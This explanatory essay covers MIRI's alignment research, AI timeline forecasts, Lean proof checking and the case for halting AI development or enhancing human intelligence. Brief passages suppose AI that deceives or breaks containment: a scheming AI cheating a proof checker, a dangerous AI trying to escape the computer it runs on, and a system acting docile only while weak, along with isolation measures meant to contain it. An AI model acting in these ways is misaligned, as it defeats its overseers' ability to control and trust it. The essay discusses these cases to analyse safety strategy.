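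Bowkis and colleagues see two ways that automation might still work. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check, then test whether good performance carries over to tasks that they can't check. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably, which is one form of scalable oversight. Neither method is ready, and the second still has no good way of dealing with pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions.

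### What a machine-checked proof settles

Trust is much less of a problem in mathematics, because software can check a Lean proof regardless of who wrote it or why. Epoch AI's set-up also assumes that the author might be trying to cheat. Its checker starts from a trusted statement of the problem, runs the AI's submission in isolation, and accepts the submission only if it proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms. A proof that passes can therefore be trusted even if a scheming AI wrote it, barring software bugs, which Epoch expects to cause very few false results.

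Checking proofs in Lean answers part of MIRI's objection about judges, since nobody has to decide whether a brilliant argument contains a hidden flaw. It can also be much faster. Human referees can take months or years to check a major proof, while OpenAI reports that translating its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verifying it took 17 hours. Writing a Lean proof can still take a lot of work. One 18-page AI proof became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the standard Lean library did not yet contain.

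People still have to check that the statement being proved is the right one. SiliconANGLE (2026) says that, for ten results OpenAI released in August, a mathematician must confirm that each formal statement expresses the original problem and judge whether the result matters. This is usually manageable for an Erdős problem, because mathematicians agreed long ago on what the question meant. In alignment theory, choosing the right statement is the hard part. Suppose an AI proves that every agent satisfying condition C keeps its original goals when it rewrites itself. If no agent can satisfy C, the theorem is true but useless. People could guard against this by also demanding a proof that some agent satisfies C, much as Garrabrant and colleagues did for their test. They would still have to decide whether C's definition of a goal is relevant to what they care about.

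A proof can also be correct without helping anyone understand the subject. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced of it before it is released. If theorems are meant to help people understand alignment, a proof of that length may be of little use until someone has spent years working out why it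 works.

A correct proof does not make it safe to run the system that wrote it. A dangerous AI could produce correct mathematics while trying to escape the computer it runs on. Developers could reduce the risk by letting only proofs of statements that people had written in advance leave that computer, but then the AI would contribute no concepts of its own.

Lean also can't check whether a theorem applies to a particular machine. A theorem about agents and their goals applies to a neural network only if someone can identify the network's goals, and scientists still largely don't understand how to do that.

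## When and why did MIRI come to expect advanced AI sooner?

How much faster alignment theory must progress depends on how much time is left before advanced AI. An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI, usually AGI, will arrive. MIRI's timelines have become much shorter since 2013, and the change began years before ChatGPT. The evidence comes from remarks by different people, who often left AGI undefined, so it shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

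### MIRI's forecasts from 2013 to 2018

MIRI's early post *When Will AI Be Created?* explained that the date matters because people should start preparing now if AI is several decades away, but can turn to other problems if it is a few thousand years away. In 2013, Yudkowsky wished that the default date for AI were 2055 instead of 2035. This wasn't a forecast, but it suggests that he found the 2030s plausible.

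The nearest thing to a baseline for MIRI's views dates from around the time of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In early 2013, Bostrom and Vincent Müller had asked the hundred most-cited living AI researchers when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers of the 29 who replied were a 10% chance by 2023, 50% by 2048 and 90% by 2080, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Most MIRI researchers then roughly agreed with the first two dates but thought AI could arrive well after 2080.

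By April 2017, MIRI's research staff on average gave AGI a moderately higher probability of arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). They did not agree on a date, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

MIRI's researchers gave four reasons for expecting advanced AI sooner. AI was attracting more talent and funding, leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal, and groups of this kind were starting to look profitable. The fourth reason was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. The researchers were impressed that existing techniques, with plenty of computing power, had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest within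 months, though they did not regard AlphaGo as a great conceptual advance. They concluded that AI might need fewer new ideas than they had thought to match people in other fields.

MIRI changed its plans accordingly. If AGI was closer, fewer new organisations would have time to enter the field, so MIRI's relationships with OpenAI and DeepMind mattered more. MIRI also became more interested in research that could produce results quickly, and in research on systems resembling the machine learning of the day. It kept its new exploratory work private, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer. Soares expected less progress on some of the older theory. On a five-point scale, he gave MIRI's work on logical uncertainty and a related problem a 5 for both 2015 and 2016, but predicted a 2 for 2017. His predictions reflected both how many hours researchers would spend on each area and how hard he thought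 it was.

That October, MIRI (2017) publicised Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky found it hard to guess how many insights AGI still required. He expected it to be just as hard after the next breakthrough, and thought it would probably stay hard until "very near the end".

In November 2018, MIRI (2018) reported that many of its staff were somewhat alarmed by how fast machine learning was progressing, though quite uncertain about how long humanity had. It still seemed "very possible" to them that, if MIRI could hire the right people quickly, they could clear up enough of the confusion around alignment before anyone built AGI. So for at least a year and a half, MIRI had shorter timelines but had not concluded that the theory would come too late.

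### From GPT-3 to the 2023 staff poll

Much of that hope depended on the research directions that Soares judged in December 2020 to have largely failed. Earlier that year OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a description or a few examples. It worked much like its predecessor but was over a hundred times larger.

*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) gave the most detailed account of why someone at MIRI expected AGI soon. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated a 65% chance that by 2070 people would be able to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as scientific research and strategy, makes plans, and understands what it could do with power. Soares gave about 85%, although for a slightly broader kind of system.

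His main argument was that nearly all the known obstacles to AGI had fallen. Fifteen years earlier, people could say that AGI was far off because AI could not recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. Now, when pressed for new obstacles, researchers became vague. He thought this was what to expect when a technology is fairly close, although things can look much the same when it is a little further off. He would not have been shocked to learn that some group was on the brink of AGI, but he thought it might also take two, ten or twenty years. He didn't know of any hurdle that had to be cleared first, and thought one or two more key insights might be enough for the remaining obstacles to fall quickly.

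Carlsmith thought a shortage of named obstacles might be weak evidence about how many there are, since people often invent concrete tests for AI only once it is good enough to make them interesting. Engineers can list what a fast interstellar spacecraft would need because they understand the physics, but nobody understands intelligence that well, and he wouldn't trust researchers to recognise a hurdle if there was one. The comparison with brain emulation also worried him, since after fifty years of impressive neuroscience the work might still be less than half done. He said he wouldn't be that shocked if AGI came in five years, mainly because scaling up systems like GPT-3 might work, but two years seemed a stretch.

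Soares thought that really good programming and theorem proving were "a hair's breadth away" from full AGI, while Carlsmith found it more plausible that AI would learn to do human work gradually. By 2026 AI systems could solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but they still did badly at open-ended research. Unless AGI is now extremely close, this fits Carlsmith's view better.

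Yudkowsky was more reluctant to give dates, but in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) he acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* criticised a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder. Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. She put the chance at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI earlier. He had also offered the economist Bryan Caplan an even bet on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

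In *A note about differential technological development*, the 2022 essay with the model of 1,000 person-years, Soares hoped for alignment progress over "the coming years and decades", but added in a footnote that "decades" would be longer than his median. He expected more time if he assumed that things went well. These views are consistent because a good outcome is more likely when there is more time. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 40% chance of arriving later, and that alignment succeeds 5% of the time if AGI arrives within 20 years and 20% of the time if it arrives later. AGI then arrives late in about 73% of the cases where alignment succeeds. A person can therefore have a short timeline and still spend much of their effort on plans that need a long one.

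After the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky guessed that scaling it up would not be enough to reach AGI. He also guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long", meaning that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to reach kindergarten.

Some of MIRI's staff found GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT) and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that the models made these staff think it more plausible that developers could build a catastrophic AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. They already had short timelines, so this was an adjustment to their views.

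The same update reports MIRI's only detailed poll in this record. In fall 2023, most of its researchers estimated how long AGI would take, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median was 9 years, or 2032, and the mean was 14.6. A majority predicted less than ten years, but one researcher said 52. Without that answer, the mean would be 10.4 years if ten people responded, or 12.6 if twenty did.

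The median estimate among MIRI's staff therefore moved from about 2048 to about 2032 in roughly a decade, although the two estimates used different definitions and many of the people were probably different too. In 2025, MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that superhuman AI could be as little as a year or two away.

### Why scaling made AGI seem closer

AlphaGo and the GPT models were evidence that computing power could make up for missing insight, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2013, and more often than most people expected. The inference works like this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in 2015 a researcher thinks AGI is equally likely to require two more insights or ten, and that each takes five years. The expected wait is 30 years. Existing methods then master Go. The researcher would have given this an 80% chance if only two insights remained and a 20% chance if ten did. By Bayes' rule,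 the probability that only two remain is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and the expected wait falls to 18 years. A second surprise of the same size would raise the probability to 94% and reduce the wait to about 12 years. So someone's timeline can shorten by much more than the time that has passed, even if nobody has had a new insight.

The example treats the surprises as independent, which may be wrong. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner, and as many practice games as a computer can play. Success at Go is weaker evidence about tasks without those advantages, and a second success at a similar game would add little. The GPT models were stronger evidence because they handled such varied tasks.

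Developments since 2020 have supported the idea that computing power drives AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Cotra's report and concludes that AI has improved largely because companies built giant data centres. Better algorithms have mostly acted like extra computing power, as she assumed. Her reasoning has held up better than her date. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median date earlier. Companies also keep adding hardware. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) draws on Epoch AI figures, one of which is that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

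### Why alignment might still need as many insights

The same successes need not make alignment easier. MIRI argued in 2018 that humanity could reach AGI by hill climbing, with developers keeping whatever changes improve performance without understanding why they work. Evolution produced human intelligence this way. It selected people for having offspring, but they ended up with goals that only roughly matched this, such as enjoying sweet food and sex, and they later invented birth control. If developers reach AGI by the same route, they may know how to produce a capable system without knowing its goals.

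In terms of the Bayesian example, the researcher has to ask how likely AlphaGo's success would have been if alignment needed two insights, and how likely if it needed ten. If the two probabilities are equal, AlphaGo gives no information about alignment. The number of insights left before AGI goes down while the number left for alignment stays the same, so the theory falls further behind even if nothing goes wrong in alignment research.

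If scaling succeeds, it may even give theorists more work. One participant in the discussion of *A note about differential technological development* expected people to build superintelligence before they understood the basic shape of its parts. If it came out of a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds solutions by trial and error, its makers would probably have no idea what was in it. Another participant thought people already knew the basic shape, which was probably a huge language model trained further on human feedback. But this describes how to make the system, and the first participant was asking what the training would produce.

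Alignment may also benefit somewhat. If AGI resembles present machine learning, researchers know more about which systems their theory has to cover. Scaling can also provide direct evidence about alignment when the models' behaviour depends on how hard alignment is. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gave some probability to the possibility that AI systems "just do what you train them to do". Someone who holds that view can take the helpfulness of present chatbots as mild confirmation. MIRI would reply that a system that acts docile only while it is weak would look the same, so this helpfulness barely helps to decide between the two views. AlphaGo provides no evidence here, since it never had to choose between obeying its developers and doing something else.

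### What METR measures

The most widely used measure of recent progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time required for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

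In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper on time horizons, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. He stresses that it is not how long an AI can work on its own. The model usually finishes much faster than a person. He puts the historical margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and says it is larger for recent models.

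A factor of two in the time horizon matters less for forecasting than it seems. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, which is close to several estimates published since January. It would then reach a working month (167 hours) in about 13.5 months. If the horizon actually started at 8 or 32 hours, that date would shift by only one doubling, or four months. If it instead doubles every 196 days, reaching a month would take about 22 months. The date depends more on the trend than on any single measurement, and the trend has become hard to check because METR's current tasks are running out.

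It is also unclear what a one-month horizon would mean for theory. METR needs tasks that it can score and that people have already finished, so it knows how long they take. It is usually clear when a month-long software project works, but someone who spends a month looking for a better concept of a goal may not know whether they have found one. Succeeding in half of all attempts would also be remarkable in that kind of work. The horizon is better evidence about how soon AI could automate much of AI development, which might bring AGI closer.

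### How far outside forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they mean different things by AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo heads AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and publishes his probabilities for several levels of AI. Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, asks two questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on two exam-like tests and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, expert-level answers across many fields, good programming, and the ability to assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, in April and May 2026. Toby Ord has also given a forecast.

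| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question (July 2026) | A "weakly general" AI passes the four tests | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Kokotajlo (early 2026) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus, harder question (July 2026) | A general AI passes the harder tests, including the model car | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
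| Ord (2026) | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Superforecasters (2026) | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | Assumes AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Expert panel (2026) | The same | 2050 | Assumes AGI arrives before 2100 |

The forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, as well as using different definitions. Kokotajlo's date is for AI as good as the top experts, which is at least as demanding as beating nine professionals out of ten, yet it is twenty years earlier than the expert panel's.

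The panel's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which makes the forecast look earlier than it is. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the experts' unconditional median is later than 2050. However, the Forecasting Research Institute itself thinks, based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

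MIRI's median of 2032 in the 2023 poll is close to the 2026 forecast on the harder Metaculus question. In 2014 or 2020, most AI researchers would have considered such a forecast early, but it would no longer make MIRI unusual among people who follow the subject closely. MIRI still differs from most of them in what it expects to happen after advanced AI arrives.

### Ord's case for broad uncertainty

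Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), argues that choosing between short and long timelines is a mistake. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that nearly all the others are wrong. Many are also much less certain than their medians suggest, so telling a minister that AGI is "four years away" would hide most of the uncertainty. Kokotajlo's single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will have reached his threshold by then. His forecast gives 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later.

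Forecasts have moved in both directions. Within five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers, run in 2022 and repeated in 2023, the expected time until machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by about 30%. But since 2023, Kokotajlo has moved his forecast for when remote work will be automated later, while Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, whose median is 2045, has moved his earlier.

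Uncertainty does not mean that people can plan for whichever date suits them. Ord compares people who do this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wants governments to do more to prepare for AI that comes early. He also wants some people to do work that produces results only after many years, including foundational research.

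A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the milestones in Ord's *Broad Timelines* are vague and differ from one another. People may argue for years about whether an AI could take over the world, just as they argue about whether AGI already exists. The objection is fair if the aim is to score forecasts. For alignment, though, the important date is when a misaligned AI could take over, and a milestone that is easier to measure, such as passing an exam, could come years before or after it.

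In July 2026 Ord's median was still 2038. He told Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but thought it was unlikely (Wiblin, 2026). He doubts that AI systems improving themselves will set off an explosion of progress, though he takes the possibility seriously. He thinks it depends largely on whether the remaining work is hill climbing or requires rare ideas like connectionism, which is building intelligence from networks of simple units. Current systems may be able to do the hill climbing, but he hasn't seen them produce such ideas.

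Yudkowsky said in 2017 that nobody knew whether hill climbing would be enough to reach AGI or whether it would take new deep ideas, and researchers still don't know. If hill climbing is enough, AI systems could soon do much of it themselves, and AGI may arrive sooner than the most recent trends imply. If AGI needs even two or three ideas as deep as connectionism, then building it, like developing alignment theory, involves some research that must be done in sequence, and nobody knows how long either will take.

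## Could the theory arrive in time, and how much would a delay help?

Forecasts of AGI have to be compared with how fast alignment theory is progressing. The closest thing to a measurement of that pace is a set of scores MIRI gave its own work. For each year from 2015 to 2017, MIRI predicted how much progress it would make on each part of its theoretical work, then rated what it had achieved. A score of 1 meant limited progress and 5 meant sizable progress. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) collects the scores and adds predictions for 2018.

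| Topic | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | Predicted 3, rated 5 | Predicted 5, rated 5 | Predicted 2, rated 2 | Predicted 3 |
| Decision theory | Predicted 3, rated 3 | Predicted 3, rated 3 | Predicted 3, rated 3 | Predicted 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself) | Predicted 3, rated 3 | Predicted 1, rated 4 | Predicted 1, rated 4 | Predicted 2 |
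| Error tolerance (letting people correct an AI they designed badly) | Predicted 3, rated 1 | Predicted 3, rated 1 | Predicted 1, rated 2 | Predicted 2 |
| Value specification (giving an AI the right goals) | Predicted 1, rated 1 | Predicted 3, rated 2 | Predicted 1, rated 1 | Predicted 1 |

Eight of the fifteen predictions with a rating were exactly right, four were too low and three were too high. So MIRI's researchers weren't consistently too hopeful in these years. But they never gave themselves more than a 2 for error tolerance or value specification, the topics closest to making a powerful AI do what people want.

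The biggest surprises were in Vingean reflection, where a result from another area led to progress. MIRI wrote in 2017 that most of its progress there came from replacing methods based on proof with methods based on probability and related mathematics. A reasoner that proves "if my future self proves A, then A is true" contradicts itself. Logical induction allows a weaker kind of self-trust, in which the reasoner believes that A is probably true if its future self is confident of A.

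That result also came sooner than Soares had expected. In a public question session, MIRI (2016) recalled that he had named five big open problems the year before and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Garrabrant then "promptly" developed logical induction, which Soares counted as serious progress on two of them, or perhaps three. He would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach if five years had passed without a result of that calibre. He also called logical induction only one step on a path and said it was not a tool for aligning AI systems.

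We can't work out from these scores how many years of work remain. MIRI scored its own work and left out research it didn't expect to publish soon. Each score reflects the largest single result of the year, so ten modest results count the same as one. Nobody knows how many results the theory needs. Someone who extrapolated from progress on logical uncertainty in 2016 would have been much more hopeful than someone who did so a year later.

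MIRI also warned that its 2018 categories make its forecasts look more accurate than they were. The categories combine Vingean reflection with error tolerance and value specification, so a prediction that was too low for one topic in 2016 partly cancels predictions that were too high for the others.

### What theorists have said about the time remaining

Few estimates of how long the theory will take have been published, and they depend on what counts as finishing. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, gave one of the more optimistic estimates in *The Plan* (2021). He thought his approach had a better than 50% chance of working in time, even though his median estimate for AGI was only 10 to 15 years away. Success meant clearing up the basic confusions about what an agent is, then building an AI that correctly learns human values and acts to promote them.

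Wentworth's optimism depended on the field changing within about five years. He thought researchers did not yet know which questions to ask, but would soon have shared tools and a general roadmap. He based the five-year estimate on a rough look at the rate of progress and a gut feeling about how close the concepts were.

Those five years are nearly over. *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) reported that theory had moved considerably faster than Wentworth expected, but that putting it into practice had gone slightly slower. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the field would change in this way, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

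His own research has produced some results. He wants to know which concepts any intelligent observer would arrive at, so that people could find them inside an AI and use them to give it a goal. He illustrates the idea with a gas, whose molecules collide so chaotically that any uncertainty about their motion soon makes everything unpredictable except a few totals, such as the energy and the number of molecules. A person and a superintelligence would therefore summarise the gas with the same few numbers.

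Wentworth and a collaborator have worked out mathematical conditions for summaries of this kind, which they call natural latents. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he writes that one could reasonably call natural latents the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and that the search for the next one is "wide open". A commenter who had not followed the work in detail since mid-2024 thought progress was well behind what Wentworth's estimates required.

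Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, is much more pessimistic. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he wrote that handling AGI safely will probably require solving philosophical problems that people today can't solve in the time available, which he put at "some decades". In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help, he compares the task to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon in 15 years. He takes success to mean understanding values, intelligence and self-modification well enough to put a mind into an unusual but stable state, and he doubts that people could do this in 15 years, or even 50.

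Vanessa Kosoy, who approaches alignment through the mathematics of learning, has described a goal that is easier to recognise. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out a hypothetical design for an AI that would reliably learn a user's values and act on them. Someone could propose such a design long before anyone shows that it works, so we can infer little from its existence about how much time is left.

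Benson-Tilsen says in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that Abram Demski largely agrees with the picture of AGI's arrival in *AI 2027*. If that picture is right, even Wentworth's schedule from 2021 would have been too slow.

The commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update thought ten years might be enough to solve the technical problem, so estimates run from about a decade to more than 50 years. The estimates come from people who know the subject, but they are judgements about different tasks. A design that works for one user's values could arrive well before a general account of minds.

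### The chance of finishing first

Let S be the number of years of sequential work the theory still needs, and let m be the median number of years until AGI arrives. Suppose that each year, if AGI has not arrived yet, it has the same chance of arriving. Then the chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m), which halves every m years.

Now suppose governments halt progress toward AGI for d years while alignment research continues as before. AGI can overtake the research only in the other S − d years, so the chance that the theory comes first is

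2^(−(S − d)/m), for d up to S.

If the halt lasts at least as long as the research, the theory is certain to come first.

If we assume S = 25, from Soares's illustration, and m = 9, from the 2023 poll of MIRI's staff, the theory has about a 15% chance of finishing first. A 2-year delay would raise this to 17%, and a 20-year delay to 68%. If only ten years of work were left, the chance would be 46% without any delay.

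The median forecast for AGI matters a great deal. If the staff's median were still 2032, as it was in 2023, it would now be about six years away.

| Median years until AGI | 25 years of work, no delay | 25 years, 2-year delay | 25 years, 20-year delay | 10 years of work, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 31% | 10% |
| 6 | 6% | 7% | 56% | 31% |
| 9 | 15% | 17% | 68% | 46% |
| 20 | 42% | 45% | 84% | 71% |

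Benson-Tilsen thinks many people's median timelines are too short. He argues in his *FAQ* that present systems are skilful mainly where they have a lot of human work to copy, and are still far worse than people at learning from few examples and producing good new concepts. If he is right, the bottom row may be closer to the truth.

Each added year of delay helps more as the delay covers more of the remaining work. When S is 25 and m is 9, the first two years of a halt add about 2.4 percentage points. Extending the halt from 23 to 25 years adds about 14, because those two years remove the remaining danger. With most policies, one might expect the first efforts to do the most good.

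Uncertainty about S also changes the result. Suppose the theory is equally likely to need 10 years or 50, an average of 30. Using the average gives a 10% chance of success, but averaging the chances for the two cases gives 24%. Nearly all of that 24% comes from the 10-year case. Someone can therefore think the theory will probably be late and still have a good reason to work on it.

The formula also assigns no value to an unfinished theory, though Wentworth would value one highly. He wrote in *The Plan* that he would keep working on the basic confusions until AGI was about 18 to 24 months away, then put something together from whatever people understood by then. On his view, an extra year of research improves that attempt even if the theory remains incomplete, so a short delay helps more than the table indicates.

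### Two years, ten years, or until the theory is ready

MIRI's proposals make sense if S is large, because a fixed pause of two years would do little for a theory that needs 25 years. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI writes that Yudkowsky considers the minimum policy to be an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement with "actual teeth". If governments won't agree to that, MIRI would like them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or impose a moratorium later.

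Until recently, MIRI had more hope for a technical solution, because it thought such an agreement would obviously be difficult. It changed its mind because it became less hopeful about finding the solution in time, and because the public and policymakers responded better than it expected to warnings about extinction. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

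In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* about gaining an extra year or two. On the assumptions behind MIRI's position, that would raise the chance of finishing the safety work before AGI by about two percentage points. Someone who thinks little work remains could expect a much larger gain. If the work needs three more years and the median estimate for AGI is also three years away, a two-year delay raises the chance of finishing first from 50% to 79%. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether a two-year delay is a serious proposal.

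Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures, has proposed something in between. Its Plan A would replace the race to superintelligence with about a decade of slower, more transparent development. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the decade is meant to give people time to solve alignment, share the benefits of AI and keep power from becoming too concentrated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) stresses that the plan is a recommendation, not a forecast.

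If a decade of slower development delayed AGI by a full ten years, the chance of finishing 25 years of work before AGI arrives would rise from 15% to 31%, and ten years of work would certainly be finished in time. But AI would still advance during the slowdown, so the real delay would probably be less than a decade.

### People who could do the work faster

A halt gives current researchers more time, but Yudkowsky and Soares would rather leave alignment to people with enhanced cognitive abilities. In a note to the 2024 update, MIRI says they think humanity should not attempt the technical work at its current level of ability.

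Soares also sees a practical advantage for regulators in human enhancement. If governments stopped AI development, they would later have to decide when it was safe to resume, which is hard to judge without a theory. They could more easily judge whether a method of human enhancement had worked, and the risks would be much lower. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls enhancement the most promising option they know of after a halt, but recommends investing in several others too.

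Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability, which only about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He favours germline engineering, which means choosing or editing the genes of a future child. Researchers can already learn which gene variants are linked to intelligence by comparing large numbers of living people. The main unsolved problem is making a cell that has the chosen genes and is in the right chemical state to develop into a healthy baby.

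In one of his calculations, strong selection based on existing genetic data adds more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points, which is less than half of his target of seven standard deviations. Reaching the target would require better genetic predictors, stronger selection, or parents who were already far above average. He also hopes to enhance many people, because qualities like wisdom and philosophical insight may be harder to produce deliberately than high intelligence, and some of those people might have them by chance.

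The children would then have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for this, while a commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026) thinks an enhanced child born today would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, adds 15 to 30 years for the technology to come into wide use. By his figures, enhanced people would start contributing to science in 35 to 50 years. If the median time to AGI is nine years, the chance that AGI takes that long is between 2% and 7%.

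Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it would require serial research of its own. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* points out that nobody knows how to make an adult brain much more intelligent, that each experiment could take months or years, and that researchers would have to learn from one before designing the next. He expects this to take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. MIRI's update mentions uploading, or running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would be very difficult, and dangerous because even partial success could be a major advance toward AGI.

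Enhancement therefore depends on a long halt, and a halt may not be enough without enhancement. Suppose, with invented figures, that present-day researchers would need 100 years to develop the theory, while enhanced researchers could start in 30 years and finish it ten years later. If the median time to AGI is nine years without a halt, the enhanced researchers have a 5% chance of finishing before AGI. A 30-year halt raises that to 46%. Without enhancement, the same halt leaves 70 years of work to do after it ends, and the chance is about 0.5%.

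Benson-Tilsen thinks that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even without a halt. In his example, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and making the world safe after 40 years instead of 50 reduces the risk of extinction by about five percentage points. If the chance is 10% a year, the reduction is about one point. He also notes that if humanity has one long-term solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer, which matches the formula, where subtracting a year from S has the same effect as adding a year to d.

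Millidge objects that enhanced humans would pose a worse alignment problem than AI. He concludes, as quoted in a reply titled *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, that people overlook this problem only because they assume humans and their enhanced descendants have some special access to human values. One answer, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is that modestly smarter people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. That is reassuring about the first enhanced generation, but less so about later ones that change themselves further.

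### What people lose by waiting

A halt also postpones whatever good superintelligence could do. Nick Bostrom examines this downside in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is launched successfully. If failure kills everyone at once, launching it now gives existing people more years on average than never launching it, as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years of life, that limit would fall to 33%.

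The best time to launch depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because too many people would die during the wait for so small a reduction in risk. These results are sensitive to how much weight future years get. When Bostrom values each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait at the 1% rate rises from zero to 29 years.

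MIRI would disagree with Bostrom more about how the risk falls over time than about the value of the lives. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls gradually, while in Soares's model it stays high until the serial work is complete. Suppose a 25-year wait is certain to remove the risk. With Bostrom's figures and a constant death rate, about 54% of people would survive the wait, and average remaining life would be roughly 770 years. Launching now gives an average of 14 years if the risk is 99%, and 700 if it is 50%. Waiting is better for existing people whenever the present risk is above about 45%. So even someone who cares only about people alive today could support a long halt if it were very likely to produce the theory.

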